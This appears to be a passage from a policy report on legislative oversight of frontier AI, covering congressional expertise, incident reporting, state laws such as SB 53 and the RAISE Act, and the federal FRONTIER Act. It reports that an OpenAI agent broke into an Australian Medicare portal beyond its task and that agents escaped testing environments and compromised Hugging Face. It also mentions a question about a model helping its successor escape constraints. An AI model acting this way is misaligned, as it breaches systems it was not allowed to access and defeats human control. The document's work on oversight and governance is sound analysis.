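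No single body replaced the Office of Technology Assessment. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, mostly from existing research. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, began doing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. Fellowships place scientists and engineers in congressional offices, usually for a year or two. A 2019 review that Congress requested from the National Academy of Public Administration favoured strengthening the existing bodies over reviving the old office.

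The experts still exist, but they are spread out, and legislators have less control over what they study. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The law also let the office's board issue subpoenas by majority vote. That power could matter more for AI than the office's reports, because much of what legislators need to know is in company files.

### Inspections and complaints

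Even legislators who understand AI well need a way to find out what is happening inside companies such as OpenAI. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for Congress to find out what government agencies are doing. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to examine an agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy. Legislators then mostly wait for complaints.

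Other scholars had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it carried out few inspections. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that legislators had good reason to rely on complaints instead. Legislators who carry out inspections spend time on conduct that bothers nobody, and they miss many violations because they check only a sample. If they wait for complaints, other people do most of the searching. They can also take credit for helping someone with a grievance, but they get no credit for an inspection that finds no problems.

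This works only if someone outside can notice the violation, as a farmer does when an agency refuses a payment. No outsider knows when a company's unreleased model has deceived its testers, or when engineers have switched off a safeguard to finish a project on time. Employees who work with the model may not know either. Those who do know risk their careers by complaining, and may own shares that would lose value if they did.

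Complaints must also be believable. Arthur Lupia and McCubbins showed in 1994 that legislators can learn from a complaint only under certain conditions, such as when the person making it would be penalized for lying. Legislators hear many warnings about AI from campaigners, rival companies and former employees. Unless they can check these warnings, they cannot easily tell which describe real failures and which serve the speaker's interests.

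McCubbins and Schwartz wrote about agencies, which Congress creates and funds and whose records it can usually demand. Private developers have no general duty to open their records to legislators. Legislators' preference for waiting for complaints is therefore riskier with AI, because if they hear none, they may assume nothing is wrong.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister later gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then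 turned to Medicare's statistics portal. There it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

Australian officials learned of this almost three months later, and the delay had several parts.

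| Period in 2026 | Days | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI has no known record of the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI's security team has documented it but has not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The warning travels from an agency inbox to the prime minister's office |

Services Australia, the victim, had raised no alarm. OpenAI's email went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Government procedures were clearly poor, but they account for only nine of the 92 days.

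A duty to report a breach within three days of discovering it would have removed most of the 29 days after discovery but none of the 54 days before it. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), this review followed a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, agents escaped their testing environments and compromised Hugging Face, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). Without the July incident, OpenAI might not have looked back at the June runs so soon, or at all.

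Random inspections would have been unlikely to find the breach sooner. Even if inspectors read a million out of two billion runs, their chance of picking any particular run would be one in 2,000. Inspectors would do better to examine how the company searches its own records. They could, for example, stage harmless break-ins on test systems and measure how many the company's monitoring catches and how quickly.

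The timing also matters for which stages of development a law should cover. OpenAI says the access happened during internal training and evaluation, so a rule requiring tests only before release would not have prevented it.

### Australia's response

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began a rapid review. In PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the government asked whether reporting duties, offences and penalties were adequate for incidents involving AI. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations, but the one on reporting was cautiously worded. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026)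 notes that accepting it created no duty and set no start date.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government intends to go further and create an AI safety regulator. Companies could face significant penalties if they refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cybersecurity incidents to the government quickly. Ministers were already working towards AI legislation, and the breach strengthened their case for introducing it in 2027. That would be quick compared with the EU's AI Act, but parliament would still be responding to a problem it had not known to look for.

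Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. It was close to the best warning a legislature can hope for, because it embarrassed the government without doing much harm. But Australia had no control over how much harm it did, and an agent with the same access to a more important system could have caused serious damage in the 83 days before OpenAI sent its email.

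The planned penalties need careful design, because a company that has to pay for every incident it finds has a reason not to search. Fining companies only for late reports, with the deadline running from discovery, removes the penalty for finding an incident, but a company could still avoid fines by discovering very little. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps against harmful conduct by their models. Punishing neglect is right in principle, but the offence could also make a company's lawyers nervous about a voluntary search like the one OpenAI conducted. American aviation partly solves the problem of discouraging disclosure with a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which gives pilots limited protection from penalties if they promptly report their own mistakes. Legislators could combine similar protection for prompt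 reports with a duty to monitor and heavy penalties for concealment.

### What parliamentary inquiries can find out

Australia's parliament learned a lot after the breach became public. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) describes a hearing in Sydney on 6 October at which OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, appeared but Sam Altman did not. In November, a request from Senator Fatima Payman led the government to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. These show almost hour by hour how the government handled the warning, but contain far less about the 83 days before it arrived, because parliament could demand the government's files more easily than OpenAI's.

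New disclosures still came from the company. Four days before the hearing, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported one. A legislature that relies on a company to report on itself cannot tell whether the company has disclosed everything.

American legislators had tried to find out more in August. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes letters from House Democrats to AI companies about the summer's security incidents. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. The Democrats also wanted chief executives to testify under oath, but members of the minority party cannot call a hearing or issue a subpoena, so they had to ask the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, two days after the letters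 went out. A committee that had subpoenaed all such records could have learned of the breach weeks before Australia did.

Democrats take control of House committees in January 2027 and will then be able to subpoena AI companies. The 2026 election therefore increased the chance that Congress will learn what happens inside these companies, even though few people voted with that in mind. Committees can use this power immediately, without a new law or the president's signature. Subpoenas are still a poor substitute for regular reporting, because a committee has to know roughly what to ask for.

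### What legislators think voters want

*Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), by David Broockman and Christopher Skovron, compared what 3,765 American politicians believed about opinion in their districts with estimates of actual opinion. The politicians, mostly state legislators and candidates for state legislatures, answered questions on nine issues, including gun control, immigration and abortion. In 2014, politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative positions, Republicans more than Democrats. Republicans and Democrats gave different answers even about the same district, so the error did not come only from the kind of district they represented.

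Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians may be misled by the people who contact them. Republican citizens had been especially likely to write to or call legislators in the years before the survey. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes, points to interest groups as another source of error. Senior congressional staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had a more distorted picture of what constituents wanted.

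This could easily happen with AI. AI companies have expertise that legislators lack and an interest in how legislators see the public, so an office that calls one to understand a bill may also absorb its view of what voters will accept. But the bias that Broockman and Skovron found may not carry over directly, because opinion on AI does not divide neatly between left and right. The survey on disaster preparedness, which found that legislators underestimated how much voters cared about it, is probably a closer guide. A legislator could know that most people want AI safety rules and still be wrong about how many would change their vote over them.

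Accurate information about their voters can change how legislators vote. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested this in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). Before a special session of the New Mexico legislature in summer 2008, they surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals. They sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with opinion in their districts. Because the legislators were chosen at random, the information must have caused most of the difference.

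The experiment had favourable conditions, because it concerned one proposal in a short session and most legislators probably had no long-standing position on it and little other evidence of their voters' views. Many AI bills share these features, which makes the result encouraging. A larger attempt later failed. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 legislators access to data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11 per cent looked at the data, and those who did were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards.

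Relevance most likely explains the difference. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators a figure about a vote they were about to cast, while Kalla and Porter offered data on many issues that legislators had to look up themselves. A group that wants to influence a vote on frontier AI would probably do better to send each member a single result from their own district in the week of the vote. The survey question would have to be fair, because a legislator who spots a loaded question will ignore the answer.

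### Letters written by AI

Legislators have traditionally learned what constituents think from their letters, which AI has made much easier to produce. In *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could tell AI-written messages from human-written ones. In 2020 they sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators on subjects such as guns, abortion and schools. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the rest. Kreps and Kriner used the reply rate as a sign of whether legislators' offices took an email seriously. The rate was only about 2 percentage points lower for the AI-written emails.

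The replies show that most offices failed to filter out the machine-written letters. A reply does not prove that the letter changed anyone's mind, or even that the legislator read it, because many offices send standard answers. GPT-3 is now old, and a current model could write thousands of letters that each mention a different street, job and family worry, so offices are unlikely to do better today by reading more carefully.

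Fraud of this kind predates AI. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that the broadband industry had paid for a campaign that sent more than 8.5 million fake comments about internet rules to a federal regulator in 2017, and over half a million fake letters to Congress. AI removes much of the remaining cost and makes the letters less repetitive. Repetition was one of the ways investigators could recognise a campaign.

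Legislators may come to believe false letters, but it could do as much damage if they stop believing real ones. A handful of worried constituents who write about an AI company would look the same as a campaign by its competitor. Members would then rely more on people they already trust, including donors and lobbyists they have met. Public meetings and polls with random samples are harder to fake. An office could also ask correspondents to confirm that they live in the district, though some real constituents would not bother.

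### Governing medicines and aircraft without mastering them

Legislatures have long governed technologies that their members do not understand. Few members of the US Congress could judge a drug trial or certify an aircraft engine, and they are not expected to. Congress delegates those decisions to agencies with expert staff and requires companies to supply the evidence.

American drug regulation shows how much this arrangement can achieve. Congress made the main political choices when it required proof of safety in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962, and left the pharmacology to others. A company must file its plans with the Food and Drug Administration before it first gives a new drug to people, and can start after 30 days if the agency does not object. During a trial, it must report within seven days any unexpected death that the drug may have caused. It cannot sell the drug until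 the agency has reviewed the results. Because the company must disclose what it is doing while the drug is still experimental, the agency does not depend on complaints from the public.

A comparable AI law would require developers to notify an agency before they train or internally use a model above some threshold, and to report serious incidents from then on. The industry has not consistently supported an approval system. Altman backed licensing in 2023, but by June 2026 he was urging Congress to fund government testing rather than require approval before release, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. The government would learn more from publicly funded tests, but without the power to withhold approval, an agency that found a serious danger would have to persuade the company to wait.

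A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but developers can change an AI model every few weeks or connect it to new tools. Drug regulators also have decades of experience with trials, while METR has struggled to find tasks long enough to measure the best models. An AI agency would therefore probably make more mistakes than a drug regulator, and it should have the power to reopen its decisions. It would still be better placed to decide than legislators, who would know even less, or companies, which have more to gain from a favourable answer.

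When Congress delegates oversight to an agency, the agency can also lack the knowledge it needs, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the certification on its behalf, and its own staff did not fully understand flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A House committee later obtained internal documents and concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency, and Congress tightened the certification rules in 2020.

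The crashes left wreckage, flight recorders and grieving families, so investigators could establish the cause and the public could demand a response. An internal failure at an AI company may leave no evidence except in the company's own logs. An AI agency would therefore need more access than an aviation regulator, including the right to copy those logs and question staff before anything has visibly gone wrong.

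Testing AI would also require people who understand what they find. After Australia announced its plans, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find capable testers and how anyone would know they were capable. AI companies can pay such people far more than a government normally does. A legislature may have to allow unusually high salaries, or pay independent testers and make sure they do not depend on the developers for their next contract.

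Legislators who delegate still have to make choices that no expert can make for them, such as how much risk the public should bear and which body should have the power to stop a company. The Ohio legislators were unsure about these choices. Legislators can also create an agency, take credit for it and then give it too little money to do its job. Voters would have little chance of noticing before an accident, since they can't easily tell whether an inspector found no problems because there were none or because the agency was underfunded.

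## The record of AI legislation in California, New York and Congress

By December 2026 three American states had enacted laws on frontier AI, and Congress had enacted none. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a free-market research institute in Washington, lists the states as California, New York and Illinois. Their laws mainly require developers to publish specified information. The legislatures of California and New York had each passed a stricter bill first, but California's governor vetoed that state's bill and New York's governor had the other rewritten.

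| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Power to stop a model before it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Would have banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk |
| SB 53, California | Law, in force since January 2026 | None, but large developers must follow their own published safety plans |
| RAISE Act, New York | Law, takes effect in January 2027 | The legislature's version banned some releases, the final version does not |
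| California's November 2026 report | Recommendations | Would let the state order shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement |
| FRONTIER Act, Congress | Bill in committee, with a revision published in November | Would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for limited periods |
| SAFE AI Act, Congress | Outline of a bill | Would include an emergency power to stop dangerous models |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises by six companies | None |

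### SB 1047 and its veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in early 2024. The first version, described in Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation*, would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. It would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check who their biggest customers were and what they wanted the computing power for. Legislators dropped the division that summer after the industry objected.

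The version they passed covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing the model or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have used or released the model. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The attorney general would have been able to sue over a violation that created an imminent threat to public safety, even if no one had been hurt.

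SB 1047 would therefore have imposed advance controls on training, internal use and release. It would still have been much weaker than a licensing requirement, because developers would have judged the risks themselves first, and a court would have decided, perhaps years later, whether that judgement was reasonable.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and several prominent investors opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from California. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He argued in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also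 objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

The objection about size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. It uses the same computing threshold and puts its main duties only on companies with high revenue. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature concedes that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be needed. SB 53 differs from the vetoed bill more in what it omits, including the ban on unreasonable risk and the requirement to be able to shut a model down, which were among the provisions the industry had fought hardest. In fairness to Newsom, a report by experts he appointed after the veto had recommended an approach based on disclosure and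 outside verification.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and what they do about them. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

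Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* sets out most of the other duties. Before releasing a new model, developers must publish a report on its capabilities and risks. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it imminently threatens the public. Employees get protection from retaliation and a confidential way to raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a millionth of Anthropic's stock-market value in November 2026.

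The California Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's legislators, describes these requirements as largely about public reporting. The law goes beyond disclosure mainly by making large developers comply with their own frameworks. A company breaks the law if it releases a model above a level of risk it promised not to exceed. But the company chooses that level, and it can change its promise later if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law therefore lets California penalise a company for breaking a strict promise, but not a competitor that does the same thing after promising less.

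SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The state could not get this information from a rule on releases, but the law does not give the office power to stop the internal use.

The bill was stronger earlier in 2025. According to a July analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have required annual third-party audits, starting late enough for an auditing industry to develop. The committee also noted that developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to keep that ability. By September the sponsors had amended the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to the committee's later analysis (2025), and the final law has no audit requirement.

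SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident has turned out to be a more serious weakness. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 hurt nobody. Even if it had broken into a Californian agency instead, SB 53 would probably not have required a report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* similarly suggests that state laws may be ill-equipped for events like the Hugging Face incident in July. Legislators passed SB 53 to get early evidence about dangerous models, and a model that escapes without injuring anyone would be some of the best evidence of that kind.

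### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature went further than California's in 2025. In June it passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks and required them to report safety incidents (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The ban covered releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of damage. Penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

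In December 2025, after technology companies had lobbied against New York's RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in return for legislative leaders' promise to amend it afterwards. The amendments brought the text close to California's SB 53, removed the ban on risky releases, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and will have an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about eighteen months after the legislature passed it.

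Two legislatures voted to ban the release of dangerous models, and both governors kept the ban out of the law. Governors may be more cautious because voters hold them responsible for the whole state's economy. Some legislators may also have voted for a strict bill more readily because they expected the governor to soften or veto it, which would be an example of what Mayhew called position-taking. The large majorities for both bills are therefore weaker evidence of legislators' resolve than they seem.

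### California tries again

Newsom returned to the ideas in SB 1047 in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly escaped from their testing environments. He told state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill, which he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Term limits already barred him from another term as governor when he vetoed the bill, so fear of losing that office cannot explain the change. He may have been thinking about running for president. But the most obvious difference since the veto is the incidents, which changed his position even though they killed no one.

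The resulting report came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists its main recommendations:

- The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to prepare verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
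- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

The third proposal, a cap on recursive self-improvement, is the most unusual. Nearly all the other measures discussed here deal with a model's dangers or with what a company tells people about them. The cap would limit how companies do research, before anyone knew what the resulting model could do. It would also apply inside the company, where the pace of progress matters most. Such a cap is hard to define. The governor's office describes recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its successor without human input, so a company could avoid that description by having one engineer approve each step. A workable cap would probably have to limit something the state could measure, such as the share of a company's computing power used for research and development. Hashim and colleagues mention a proposal of this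 kind.

The shutdown power raises a similar problem. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management blog, points out that what counts as an "emergency" is a matter of judgement, so officials would have to decide under pressure what evidence was enough. It adds that a shutdown order is useless if nobody has tested how to carry it out. The report's call for verified containment plans at least addresses the second point.

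None of this is law, but Newsom has signed two related bills that help to build the workforce compulsory testing would need. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The compulsory testing, the shutdown orders and the cap all still require legislation. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start work on it with the legislature in January. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom not to wait and to call a special session or use the powers he already had.

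The Legislative Analyst's Office has analysed a proposed ballot initiative that would create an independent California AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate frontier developers. Ballot initiatives are Besley and Coate's remedy, and this one would bypass both the legislature and the governor, who has been the main obstacle so far.

### Preemption and the number of state laws

The longest fight in Congress has been over whether states should make these laws at all. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation, including the kind California was then considering. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to save the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, who withdrew her support within days. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

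The Senate was less united than the count suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters of the ban had nothing to gain from losing a recorded vote, and even Cruz voted to remove the ban. The vote still showed that preemption was hard to defend in public, partly because Republican governors and attorneys general had joined Democrats in opposing it. Supporters then tried less public routes. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill failed in December 2025. That month President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though a president cannot cancel a state law by order.

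The main argument for preemption is that companies cannot comply with fifty different sets of rules. In testimony to the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. He argued that these two states should not make AI policy for the whole nation, and that a patchwork of state rules would weaken the United States against China.

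Most bills fail, so the number pending exaggerates the problem. In 2025, 38 states adopted or enacted roughly 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Many of these cover subjects such as faked images, chatbots for children or the government's own use of AI. Only the laws in California, New York and Illinois set general safety duties for frontier developers, and the last two closely follow the first. A company that has prepared for SB 53 has done most of the work needed to comply with all three. The patchwork argument is therefore much stronger for AI law in general than for frontier AI, where the few state laws in 2026 were similar. The argument for frontier AI would become stronger if California adopted its report and other states wrote something different. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the state laws with rules abroad, finds broad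 agreement on the outlines but continuing disputes over definitions and scope, which have often held up legislation.

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force had produced 85 recommendations (Center Forward, 2026). The task force favoured regulating AI by use, for example with specific rules for doctors who use AI to treat patients. That approach suits most AI products but, like the first draft of the EU's AI Act, has no obvious place for general-purpose models.

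### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on certain state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the ban could cover all three state frontier laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but rejected its trade of state laws for federal duties, saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

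Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, which would go further than the state laws in several ways.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
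| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Does a loss of control count if nobody is hurt? | No | Depends on the evidence of increased risk | Yes |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Temporary federal orders |

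The emergency orders would be the largest change. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, internal use or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. A developer that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

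These limits would also protect companies. The bill would make such orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI criticises an earlier federal decision against an AI company, in which officials, apparently caught by surprise, used powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. An administration without a suitable law may still act in an emergency, but it will do so less predictably.

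The emergency power depends on good information, which the bill relies on private inspectors to provide. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organisation". The inspectors could see unredacted records at any time. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. This would partly solve the problem that outsiders lack the information they need to complain.

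The inspectors would still depend on the companies for their income. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies were likewise paid by the issuers of the investments they rated, and they gave high ratings to many bad mortgage investments. To guard against this, the bill requires inspectors to be independent of the industry and Congress's auditors to report on their independence every year. But only a few developers are large enough to need an inspector, so losing one client could ruin an inspection firm.

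The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has other weaknesses. Officials could raise the computing threshold by regulation but could not lower it. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. A start-up that had spent $5 billion on research but sold nothing would escape the duties for large developers because it would have no revenue. Inspectors would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an optimistic enough forecast of medical discoveries could justify almost any danger.

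The bill would also take time to work. If it had become law on 1 April 2027, officials would have had until late September to write the main rules, and existing large developers would have had until April 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The official summary mentions no such delay for the emergency orders.

Even then, a company could normally train, use and release a model without permission, because the orders would cover only dangers that are already present or impending. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an alternative, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release.

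Compulsory tests do not guarantee control either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require a federal centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so an underfunded centre would not delay releases for long.

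By Steinhauser's test, the FRONTIER Act improves on the state laws that existed in July by more than its critics acknowledged. It would replace those laws with faster reports and regular audits, and it would create a power to stop models, which no state has. It does worse against the laws states might pass next, because its preemption clause covers new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing, verification and incident reporting. It could therefore block California's plan for compulsory independent testing. It is less clear whether the clause would block state shutdown orders or a cap on recursive self-improvement, because its summary does not mention them.

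### The November revisions and the next Congress

Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that many Democrats considered the bill a nonstarter because of preemption, and that party leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them. The bill has been in committee since its introduction on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

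Trahan published a revised version on 19 November, two weeks after the election. Hashim and colleagues report that it includes a federal floor for AI legislation and treats recursive self-improvement as a separate category of catastrophic risk. A floor would normally leave states free to add stricter rules. Bureau of AI adds that the revision would penalise near misses and guarantee inspectors a place inside the companies. If these provisions become law, an incident like the Medicare breach, which hurt nobody, could lead to penalties.

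On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls the act a floor and not a ceiling for state law. Whether the emergency power would be usable depends on how much evidence an order would need and how long it would last, and neither is known because the sponsors have not yet published a bill.

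Other members have focused on the emergency power alone. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Its sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, announced it days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. By October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had said he supported a kill switch too. A more radical bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence.

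The new Congress will make some of these bills easier to pass. Hashim expects a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models. If Democrats have 56 senators, they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and, with 261 seats in the House, 29 Republican representatives. President Trump therefore has more influence over the result than any committee chair.

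He and other Republicans may ask for preemption in return. Maria Cantwell, who was in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee if Democrats won, published a framework in October that did not mention it. Thierer replied that there would be no compromise until she took preemption of state frontier AI laws seriously. Democrats could offer to override state laws in exchange for a federal power to approve models, which would be a real gain in control in advance. Giving up state powers for federal disclosure rules like those California already has would be a worse bargain.

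Hashim's forecast may be too optimistic, because his timetable requires Congress to settle thresholds, testing and preemption in months. Congress has not yet sent a frontier AI law to any president. But the sponsors of the rival bills already agree on a good deal, including incident reports and some kind of emergency order. A narrow law containing only those could pass much sooner than a full approval system.

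### Decisions made without a legislature

While these bills were pending, several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

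The accord moved much faster than any statute, and it includes the outside audits that California dropped from SB 53. But the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the early auditors may have little to measure the companies against. More importantly, the promises are voluntary. A company that fires its auditor may embarrass the president, but the accord doesn't empower any court or agency to penalize it.

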